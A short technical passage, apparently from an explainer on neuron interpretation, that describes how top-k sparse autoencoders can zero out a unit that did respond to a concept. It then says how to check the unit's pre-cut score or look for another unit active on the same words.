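Such limits can also set a unit's output to zero without any absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an autoencoder that keeps only the k highest scores sets all the others to zero, including positive ones. A unit may therefore respond to a word but output zero because k others scored higher. If its score before the cut is positive, the unit did detect the concept. If not, the next step is to look for another unit that is active on the same words.
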